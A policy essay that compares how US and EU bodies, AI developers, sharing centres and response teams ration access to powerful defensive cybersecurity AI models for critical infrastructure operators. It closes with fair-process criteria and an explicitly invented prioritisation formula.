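In 2024 the Biden administration ordered CISA to list "systemically important entities", organisations whose failure could cause cascading harm across the country. A senior official said this list would essentially replace the section 9 list, according to Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update* (2024). Because it was meant to guide federal help, including information and operational resources, it is the closest thing in American policy to a ranking for defensive AI. The legal analysis *New White House Policy Previews Increased Cybersecurity Oversight and Regulation* notes that CISA would again keep the names secret.

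CISA had begun the work before the order. Federal News Network's *CISA establishing ‘systemically important entities’ office* reported that the agency wanted to identify the first organisations by the end of September, apparently in 2023. In November 2024 a CISA official told Federal News Network that the analysis was still under way. People also disagreed about whether listed organisations should get more resources or face stricter requirements, which makes it hard for an operator to know whether it would benefit from being listed.

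It is unclear whether CISA finished its list. By June 2026, Andersen was talking about ranking specific functions and the assets that support them, and the administration was proposing cuts to the centre that had done the analysis. The roughly 100 companies that CISA had picked for direct talks by November may be what remains of that effort.

In 2019 CISA published 55 "national critical functions", such as supplying water and providing medical care, but did not rank them. Two of its regional advisers told GAO that this made everything equally critical. Only seven of the 25 officials and industry representatives GAO interviewed knew of the framework and supported it. After the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, CISA used the functions to work out which other services a fuel shortage would affect. The framework can also help an allocator see that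 a hospital depends on a particular waterworks, but it can't show which of two hospitals should come first.

CISA also collects less information itself than it used to about which operators have weak defences. In fiscal year 2020, its advisers did 80 surveys of operators' security controls. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA has since ended several free assessments, including these surveys, and now refers operators to a set of security goals with a questionnaire. A questionnaire can reach more operators, but a utility with nobody who understands its network will struggle to answer it correctly.

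The Congressional Research Service reports that since March 2025 the administration has wanted states to take over much of the work of managing risks to infrastructure. States may well know their small operators better than the federal government does. But some states had told GAO that they lacked the expertise to estimate the effects of a complex system's failure, so an allocator that relied on 50 state rankings would get some very poor ones.

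### Europe's published rule

The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022, which each member country has to write into its own law, classifies organisations mainly by sector and size. It generally covers those with at least 50 staff, or with both annual turnover and a balance sheet above €10 million. In the sectors the directive treats as most critical, including energy, banking, health and drinking water, a large organisation (usually one with at least 250 staff) is "essential" and a medium-sized one is "important". In a second group of sectors, such as food, chemicals and waste, even a large organisation is normally only "important".

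| Organisation | Staff | Usual category |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 900 | Essential |
| Water utility | 80 | Important |
| Food manufacturer | 900 | Important |
| Town waterworks with a turnover of €2 million | 12 | Not covered |

The directive makes exceptions to include some small organisations, such as one that is a country's only provider of an essential service or one whose disruption could significantly affect public safety or health. There would be a good argument for including the town waterworks if it supplied the region's only hospital, but someone would have to notice it and make that argument.

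Both categories have the same basic duties. Organisations must manage their cyber risks, which includes handling vulnerabilities, checking suppliers and planning to keep services running. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, send a fuller report within 72 hours and normally a final one a month later. Their managers must approve the security measures and can be liable for failures.

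The categories differ most in how organisations are supervised. Authorities can inspect an essential organisation at any time, but usually act against an important one only after signs of a breach. National law must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for essential organisations, and €7 million or 1.4% for important ones. European officials therefore have a power over banks, hospitals and waterworks that the EPA lacks over American water utilities. But the categories show how closely to supervise an organisation, and an allocator would be using them to decide who gets scarce defensive AI.

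### What national response teams owe the operators

NIS2 also entitles covered organisations to public help. Every EU country must have at least one response team with adequate resources. If an organisation reports a significant incident, the team should reply within 24 hours where possible, and must give advice and further technical support if asked. An organisation can also ask the team to help monitor its systems or scan them for serious vulnerabilities.

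Teams cannot do all of this for everyone at once, so the directive lets them prioritise tasks by risk. It does not specify how to measure risk, so one team could start with the hospital that has the most patients and another with the waterworks that has the weakest defences. The directive also allows countries to handle compulsory reports before voluntary ones. In a country that does this, the town waterworks, which the directive does not cover, would wait behind a food manufacturer that reported on the same day.

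None of these provisions entitles an operator to an AI model, and scanning a network does not patch it. But the teams could use defensive AI for work they already have to do. A team with a strong model and a few more engineers could check more networks each week, and the operators would not need to apply to a developer for access to a model.

Operators in Europe also fear enforcement, as American banks and power companies do, because a country may put its response team inside the authority that supervises them. Under the directive, reporting must not in itself increase an organisation's liability. This would only partly reassure the bank with the faulty login software, since supervisors could still penalise it for the fault.

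### Fourteen months late in Germany

The rule helps an allocator only in countries that have put it into law, which they were required to do by 17 October 2024. In November 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member countries for failing to report full implementation, and in May 2025 it sent formal warnings to 19. Germany's law took effect in December 2025 and covers about 29,500 organisations by official estimates. They had until early March 2026 to register, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An allocator looking for an EU-wide list of operators that April would not have found one.

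In January 2026 the Commission proposed changing the rules again, with amendments that it said would ease compliance for 28,700 companies. Lighter duties may be sensible for many of them, but moving a company to a lower category should not automatically lower its priority for help.

### Europe waits for Mythos

Even a complete list would not have given European operators access to the restricted models. No European organisation outside the United Kingdom had early access to Mythos before June, according to CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI*.

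OpenAI was quicker to offer its own model. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the company's talks with the EU, wrote to the Commission, and OpenAI began contacting member countries. He said the aim was to defend institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure. A week earlier, Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

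Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. Three days later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. An ENISA official confirmed in Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* that this was an offer and that the agency could not yet use the model. The article adds that the EU first had to set up suitable safeguards. According to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the two sides were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. It was reasonable to settle this first, because a developer could learn a great deal about a government's weaknesses from the code its model scans.

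The American directive of 12 June then made foreign access to Mythos 5 depend on a US licence. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that Dragos and Cisco kept the preview version while ENISA was cut off. ENISA had apparently not started using Mythos, so the order probably delayed its access rather than removing a tool already in use. Still, latecomers were worse off than the first partners, which could fall back on an older model.

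ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still could not access (Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026)). If defenders' head start over attackers lasts six to twelve months, as Anthropic estimated, a three-month delay is equal to a quarter to half of it.

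ENISA was also probably not the most useful single recipient. It supports and coordinates the national response teams but does not run hospitals or supervise power companies. Its tests help operators only if the findings reach a vendor or a national team that can act on them. Giving a few national teams access would have brought the model closer to the operators, though each additional team would have needed its own safeguards.

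### A short secret list or a long public rule

An allocator can cover every entry on a short list. If 200 engineers each covered one site a week, CISA could reach all 1,404 assets in about seven weeks. In 13 weeks, the same engineers would reach 2,600 German organisations, or about 9% of those the law covers. NIS2 defines which organisations are eligible for help from Germany's response team, but the team must choose which 9% receive it.

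Secrecy also has a purpose, since a public list of 88 sites whose loss would do damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina would interest terrorists. But NIS2 makes its rule for inclusion public without requiring countries to publish names. Countries keep the lists and must tell the Commission how many organisations they contain in each sector. The American list of trusted partners lacks this kind of openness.

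The European lists are also easier to use on the day a flaw becomes public, because organisations have to register contact details and the ranges of internet addresses they use. If the flaw is in a common remote-access gateway, a response team can check those addresses for it, without breaking into anything, and phone the operators that need to act. The team could then rank only those operators, perhaps by how soon each one's failure would harm people. Officials who rank operators years in advance can't know which product will turn out to be faulty.

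A size threshold would work badly for American water systems, because one set at 50 staff would leave out nearly all the rural ones. The United States has also drafted a long list, in a proposed rule that would make infrastructure companies report cyber incidents. Companies would use size thresholds and sector-specific criteria to work out for themselves whether they are covered. The size threshold rests partly on the argument that attackers are more likely to choose large companies, but an AI agent that can try thousands of networks with little effort weakens that argument. In June, Andersen could not say when the rule would be final.

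A European operator can at least read the thresholds and dispute its category with the national authority, but NIS2 gives it no procedure for disputing its place in the response team's queue.

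## Comparing the allocators

The ten cases differ widely in who made the choice and much less in who missed out.

| Case | Who chose | By what rule | Who was left out | What it achieved | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | No published threshold; it favoured software with wide reach | At first, makers of industrial controllers, most operators and CISA | Over 33,000 serious flaws found; no total for fixes | Anthropic, with no appeal |
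| OpenAI's Daybreak | OpenAI, from those who applied | Identity, trust and intended use | Operators with nobody to run the model | 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces | OpenAI, without giving reasons for refusals |
| Approved list for Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department | An unpublished check of "diversion risks" | Every foreign organisation | Access restored to over 100 organisations | One official, before a House committee |
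| Gold Eagle | The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department | None published | Operators whose flaws rank low | No count of fixes | Three departments jointly |
| FS-ISAC | A board that members elect | Size and dues | Non-members; small members get less | Cooperation during attacks, with unmeasured effect | The board, to its members |
| E-ISAC's sensors | E-ISAC and the Energy Department | A fee, with a subsidy for some small utilities | Most utilities that could not pay | Reports on Volt Typhoon seven months early | NERC, under federal oversight |
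| Water and local government schemes | Sharing centres and volunteers | Dues, or willingness to accept help | About 99% of water systems, in WaterISAC's case | Volunteers sent to 21 utilities | Boards and organisers |
| Embargoes on flaws | Finders and coordinators | Usually, who could write a fix | Operators, and sometimes large vendors | A joint repair in 2008; early leaks since | Seldom anyone |
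| Sector coordinating councils | The councils, then CISA's director | Advice only | Many small operators | Little evidence either way | Federal officials |
| Official lists | DHS in the US; national authorities in the EU | Estimated harm in the US; sector and size in the EU | Most small operators | 1,404 American assets that few officials used | Auditors in the US; national authorities in the EU |

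The smallest operators did badly under almost every allocator, usually without anyone intending it. They missed out because they had no code that reached millions of people, had nobody to run a model, had fewer than the 50 staff that bring most organisations under European law, or had no time to read alerts. Most of the rules weren't based on how much good the help would do. OpenAI and the Commerce Department checked whether a recipient was safe, and FS-ISAC sorts its members by size. The linux-distros list is the clearest exception, because its membership criteria include a record of prompt fixes.

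No allocator in the table has published how many fixes operators installed, so nobody can rank the ten by results. Their successes are also hard to compare, because a warning can go to every member at once and a volunteer can't.

### Developers

Developers know what a model can do before anyone else, and they can open or close access within hours. There is now some decent evidence that Anthropic's first choices of whom to give access did good. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared the large American firms with early access to Mythos Preview with technology firms in China and Russia, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer than before to fix the flaws reported to them. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds,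 from 1.4%.

That share fell because firms disclosed more flaws, while the number exploited did not change. If firms disclosed 1,000 flaws and attackers used 14 of them, the share would be 1.4%. If the firms then disclosed 2,500 and attackers still used 14, it would drop to about 0.6%. Mosk's result is therefore good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, which had been a worry, but weak evidence that attacks declined. Mosk also notes that a vendor's fix doesn't show whether its customers installed it.

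Companies outside the scheme also benefited. Many independent researchers are paid for each valid flaw they report, and they now had to compete with Mythos to find flaws in the chosen firms' code. Researchers who had previously searched only that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and roughly 2.5 times as many in other companies' products.

A developer can also miss a lot when deciding who gets access. Anthropic's early access included no industrial control vendors. Corman attributed this to a bias across the whole security field towards office computing and the largest companies, so another developer might well have made the same mistake. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt add in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that developers design these schemes without seeing all the threats that the government can see through classified intelligence.

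Operators abroad have even less influence. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) describes Africa's exclusion from the Mythos programme as a private American company's decision that no policy adopted in Addis Ababa, Nairobi or Pretoria could alter. Anthropic has not named most of the organisations it added in June, so outsiders can't confirm that every African organisation is still excluded, but the point about influence holds either way. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) similarly argues that a closed model leaves defence dependent on "a vendor's private allocation decisions", and treats verified access, such as OpenAI's, as a middle way.

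Anthropic can reply that it added power and water organisations within two months and had sound reasons to start with software makers. Rohlf (2025) had already argued in *The definition of cyber "defense"* that AI policy discussions define defenders too narrowly when they count only the people who watch for attacks and leave out the engineers who build the software. A developer could also keep control of its model and let someone else rank the operators, which would address most of the complaints about blind spots.

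### Regulators and other public agencies

Government agencies have advantages as allocators that no developer has. A regulator can order a utility to install a fix, an intelligence agency may know which utility foreign hackers have already entered, and Congress can question the officials in charge of either agency.

The events of 2026 are the best argument against relying on agencies. Officials forced Anthropic to switch off two models with no notice, and they never published the rule they used to decide who got Mythos 5 back. Experts also criticised the decision to have the Treasury lead Gold Eagle. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Geller that coordinating work on flaws depends on trust, which researchers and vendors have built with CERT/CC and CISA. She said the Treasury has "neither the coordination mission nor those relationships". Alex Stamos, security chief at the software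 security company Corridor, wanted the government to restaff CISA and return the job to it.

Agencies also have trouble protecting their own systems. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that an intruder got into some systems at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network in late November, and that the CIA and FBI also had recent breaches. Gold Eagle receives reports through a Carnegie Mellon platform, so the Treasury breach isn't direct evidence against it. But Moussouris warned in August that a central store of unpatched flaws would be "a juicy target", and the breaches make her warning harder to dismiss.

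An agency that only ranked operators would need to know how many people a waterworks supplies and which hospitals depend on it, but it wouldn't need a store of unfixed flaws. A thief could do less damage with the facts used for ranking than with a file of those flaws. The secrecy of June could also be avoided. NERC, for example, asks power companies what they have done about a known danger, and a federal commission decides which of NERC's standards become binding.

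### Sharing centres

Operators tell a sharing centre things they would hesitate to tell a regulator, and the centre can usually act on them quickly. The State of Wyoming says many centres have a record of passing on useful information faster than government partners. That is a general claim rather than a measurement, but it's plausible for E-ISAC, which can send a bulletin within hours.

Rationing could damage this trust, because a centre that assigned engineers would have to tell some members that others came first. Health-ISAC's *ISACs confront AI's promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing* reports that representatives of three sectors said any use of AI by the centres must preserve trust. They were discussing more modest uses, such as sending alerts faster.

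Low membership is a more serious difficulty. Corman says that participation in the sharing centre is lower in water than in any other sector, and a centre can't rank utilities it has never heard from. Centres also depend on their funders. The Center for Internet Security's *Incident Response to Ransomware at a U.S. SLTT Hospital* says that DHS at one point barred state and local governments from spending a federal grant on MS-ISAC membership, just as the centre was losing its federal money.

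WaterISAC offers small rural utilities a free year of membership, but few utilities took up its earlier free offer. A better answer would be to pay centres to help non-members as well, using a list that someone else had drawn up. Utilities could then get help without joining, and centres would not have to decide which of their members mattered most.

### Response teams

CERT/CC has persuaded competing companies to keep vulnerabilities secret until they can release their fixes together, which is about the closest precedent for rationing defensive AI. A national response team also knows which operators are currently under attack.

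But coordinators mostly dealt with software companies, and utilities heard last. CERT/CC is also short-staffed. Moussouris thinks that without more money, reports sent to its platform could wait weeks or even months for an analyst. Attackers won't wait that long. Mandiant, a security company, said in March that exploits were appearing, on average, seven days before patches.

More analysts or fewer reports would shorten the queue. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, expects most people to report flaws straight to the vendor and to use a national coordinator only for flaws that need one. His company, the Linux Foundation, and IBM with Red Hat have each started their own coordination projects, which could handle some of the reports. European law already gives response teams duties towards hospitals and waterworks, so such teams don't have to neglect operators.

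### Sector councils

Members of the electricity council would know which relay a power company can't switch off in August, while Anthropic would have to guess. A council can also propose a rule for its whole sector before anyone knows which companies the rule will favour.

Many councils rely on trade associations, though, whose job includes lobbying. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) helped defeat the EPA's inspection plan in 2023. After attacks on water systems in at least seven states, AWWA (2026) asked Congress for support that it said utilities had "long needed". Both positions were defensible, but an association that asks for money and opposes inspections might describe its sector's needs accurately and still resist any measure that would show which members fix nothing.

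The remedy is to give councils a smaller role. If the water council advised only on the rule, in a public document, it would have fewer chances to favour its own members. CISA's new power to add small operators to a council could also help.

### Selling to whoever pays most

A developer could avoid most of these decisions by selling places to the highest bidders. Ordinary models already come close to this, since anyone can buy Fable 5.2 at a published price without a committee deciding who gets it. The main attraction is speed. R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* argues that the longer banks, hospitals and utilities wait for the most powerful tools, the longer they stay exposed.

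Allocating by price works badly when most of the harm falls on people who aren't bidding. Suppose a bank expects a theft to cost it $50 million, and a town waterworks expects an outage to cost it $200,000 in repairs and lost revenue. The bank will win the auction even if the outage would close the region's only hospital. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. A gap of that size would exclude many buyers, though the current version is cheaper than the preview was. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon 2026) adds that security companies have little incentive to build products for the small, fragmented market of hospitals and utilities, so those operators may find nothing suitable to buy.

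Subsidies can give small operators money to bid with. This helps them get computing power, because developers can add more of it, but it helps much less with getting engineers in the short run. If 200 engineers are available this winter and the government hands out 400 vouchers, the price of an engineer goes up and half the vouchers go unused.

### Four conditions for fair rationing

American health insurers faced a similar difficulty in the 1990s, when patients disagreed about which refusals to pay for treatment were fair. In 1997, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin argued that people who can't agree on who should get scarce care may still accept a decision that comes from a fair process, and they set four conditions for such a process.

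1. The allocator makes its decisions and the reasons for them public.
2. Fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to meeting needs with limited resources.
3. People can challenge a decision, and the allocator revises it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
4. A regulator, or a voluntary arrangement, makes sure that the allocator meets the other three conditions.

None of the ten cases meets all four conditions. The condition about public reasons is the easiest to meet, and several old schemes meet it better than the new ones. The linux-distros criteria, the European size thresholds and WaterISAC's dues are public, and FS-ISAC describes what each tier gets. Neither AI developer fully meets this condition, and nobody outside government has seen how Gold Eagle ranks flaws, how the Commerce Department chose its 100 names or what thresholds DHS sets for its asset list.

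Officials sometimes give a reason that explains very little, such as "diversion risks" in the Commerce Department's letter. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Fidler and Kristoffersen, 2026) cautions that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices.

An allocator should consider how many people an operator serves, how much harm its failure would cause, and whether it has a record of prompt repairs. It should not consider personal contacts or ability to pay. Personal contacts probably influenced who heard about Heartbleed early. Ability to pay determined which utilities got E-ISAC's sensors until a federal subsidy helped some of the smaller ones. Whether an operator's size is relevant depends on what the allocator is giving out. A large bank needs more logins than a small one, but it may need free engineers less.

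Operators have few ways to appeal. Companies on the American section 9 list can ask DHS to reconsider, and European operators can dispute their legal category, but neither procedure covers an operator's place in the queue for help. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of withholding AI models, suggests that whoever decides on a release should write down the period considered, the groups affected, the evidence, and what would reopen the decision. A rejected utility could then see what evidence to bring. The paper also suggests tying early access for defenders to milestones, such as tested patches and support for organisations that could not otherwise produce them. This would give everyone else some idea of when the early access should end.

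Enforcement is weak almost everywhere. NERC comes closest to meeting the condition because a federal commission oversees it, but NERC has never used its powers to ration help. Volunteers police the linux-distros list. Fidler and Kristoffersen describe rival bills in Congress that would give authority over frontier models to the Secretary of Homeland Security, to private actors, or to the Commerce Department together with independent auditors. The bills address the control of dangerous models, not which hospital gets an engineer. Still, an auditor who could inspect a developer's safeguards could also check whether the developer had followed its own access rule.

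An allocator with one day to respond to an attack can't hear appeals before it acts. It can still publish its rule in advance and hear complaints the following week, so urgency is a reason to delay appeals but doesn't justify having no procedure at all.

### Proposals for differential access

In a 2025 report, Ee and Kraprayoon used the term "differential access" to mean shaping access to AI's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Several later proposals build on the idea but differ on who should be in charge.

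*Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lets AI developers decide who gets access. They would make low-risk tools widely available, control who gets medium-risk ones, and limit the most dangerous to a few defenders, chosen by how critical each one is and how securely it can use the model. The government would test models, fund research, and reward developers that helped important operators. The proposal resembles what Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026, but with more federal funding.

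Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, writing for the same institute after Mythos appeared, would give the White House the leading role. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the National Security Council would run a task force to find where access would do the most good. The cyber director and the budget office would then negotiate agreements with developers on behalf of agencies, contractors and outside operators. The agreements would cover cheaper models as well as the strongest ones. A single negotiator could get better terms than thousands of utilities negotiating separately. But in April, White House officials worried that wider access to Mythos would slow down the government's own use of it, so the negotiator would have its own interest in who gets access.

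Ee and Kraprayoon propose a programme like Operation Warp Speed, which sped up the rollout of Covid-19 vaccines in America, but they don't name a single agency to lead it. The government would choose which defenders to help first, either by how many customers they reach, which favours cloud and security companies, or by how much harm their failure would cause, which favours power and water. Partners would then turn general models into tools that a utility can run, and test them on software replicas of real control systems. Finally, publicly funded engineers would work inside the organisations that need them. This plan gives more weight to the shortage of skilled staff than the others do. A federal health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on similar tools for hospitals.

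*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes that the executive branch act as a clearinghouse for the next few months, led by the Treasury as the June order provides. Congress would pay for work in sectors that can't afford it. In the longer term, the agencies responsible for each of the 16 sectors would develop the expertise to do more themselves. This would eventually involve the departments that know power stations and waterworks, but building up agencies takes years, and operators have perhaps a few months of advantage over attackers.

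Under all four proposals, operators need more than a login. Neither *Beyond Glasswing* nor the Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt memo describes what a utility could do if the government put it last in line for access.

### An invented example

Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" at a security conference in August, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. A formula helps to show what that would require. Suppose an allocator has a few slots, each consisting of a strong model and a small team of engineers for a year. It could estimate the value of a slot as follows:

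Value per slot = yearly chance of a serious attack × proportional cut in that chance if all findings are fixed × share of findings fixed × people affected.

The result is the expected number of people the slot would spare from a serious attack each year. Every figure in the table is invented.

| Recipient | Chance of attack | Cut if all is fixed | Share fixed | People affected | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
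| Large utility | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 5,000,000 | 12,000 |
| Small utility | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 25 |
| Equipment maker | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 20,000,000 | 24,000 |
| Shared team for 50 small utilities | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10,000 each | 6,250 |

The small utility has the weakest defences but still gets by far the lowest value, partly because it serves few people and partly because it has nobody to fix the problems the model finds. A shared team raises the fraction of those problems that get fixed from 0.1 to 0.5, so each utility's value rises from 25 to 125, and the total for 50 utilities is 6,250.

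That is still about half the large utility's 12,000, but the large utility could probably buy similar tools itself. If it did, the free slot would cut its chance of an attack by only 0.05 instead of 0.2. The slot's value would fall to 3,000, making the shared team the better choice. An allocator that ignores what applicants can buy for themselves will keep giving slots to the applicants that need them least.

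The equipment maker ranks first because one repair reaches 20 million people if customers install it. If only 4% of the findings led to installed fixes, the maker's value would drop from 24,000 to 3,200. Anthropic's ledger lists roughly that share of reported flaws as fixed in the code, before any customer installs the fix. The ranking depends just as much on the chance of attack. If attackers turned to small utilities and the yearly chance there rose from 0.05 to 0.2, the shared team's value would be 25,000, which exceeds even the maker's original 24,000.

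No single body knows all these numbers. Intelligence agencies, response teams and E-ISAC know the most about who is likely to be attacked. The developer knows what its model tends to find, and the operator or its contractor knows how exposed the plant is. Sector regulators can estimate how many people a failure would affect, and the Energy Department's models can help them account for effects on other facilities, such as a hospital that depends on a particular substation. A state commission that sets electricity rates may know whether a utility could pay for the tools itself.

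The share of flaws that will be fixed is the hardest figure to learn in advance. Only the operator or vendor knows it, and an applicant that wants a slot has a strong incentive to overstate it. American states nominated borderline assets even when a place on a list brought them only a little grant money. An allocator would do better to look at past repairs, as the linux-distros list does, or to have a regulator require the figures. Judging by past repairs would still be unfair to an operator whose record is poor because it never had any staff, so the allocator should judge such an operator by what it could fix with the shared team's help.

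The shared team's figure of 0.5 may be optimistic. One engineer covering 50 utilities would have four to five working days a year for each, which might be enough to change passwords and disconnect an exposed controller but not to replace old equipment. A team of four would have about 18 days for each utility, but it would use engineers who could have worked elsewhere, and the formula counts it as one slot, the same as a single engineer.

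The formula also counts every affected person equally, however badly an attack harms them. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest considering how long a service would take to restore, since a well-protected part of the grid might recover in hours and a damaged water plant in days. Multiplying by days lost would help. The formula also leaves out the risk that a recipient leaks the model, and it can count the same person twice, because some of the 20 million people counted for the equipment maker may also be customers of the large utility.

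The formula also omits fairness to small communities, a gap that better data wouldn't fill. The shared team lowers each small-town resident's yearly risk by 1.25 percentage points. Each customer of the large utility gets a reduction of 0.24 points, or 0.06 if the utility can buy similar tools. Town residents benefit at least five times as much per person, but on the original figures the towns rank below the city because they have fewer people. Someone who thinks that everybody has an equal claim to safe water might reserve a slot for the towns anyway. Taking that slot from the equipment maker would reduce the total benefit by 17,750 on the formula's measure. The formula can't determine whether fairness justifies that loss, but using it would require whoever decides to state the loss openly.
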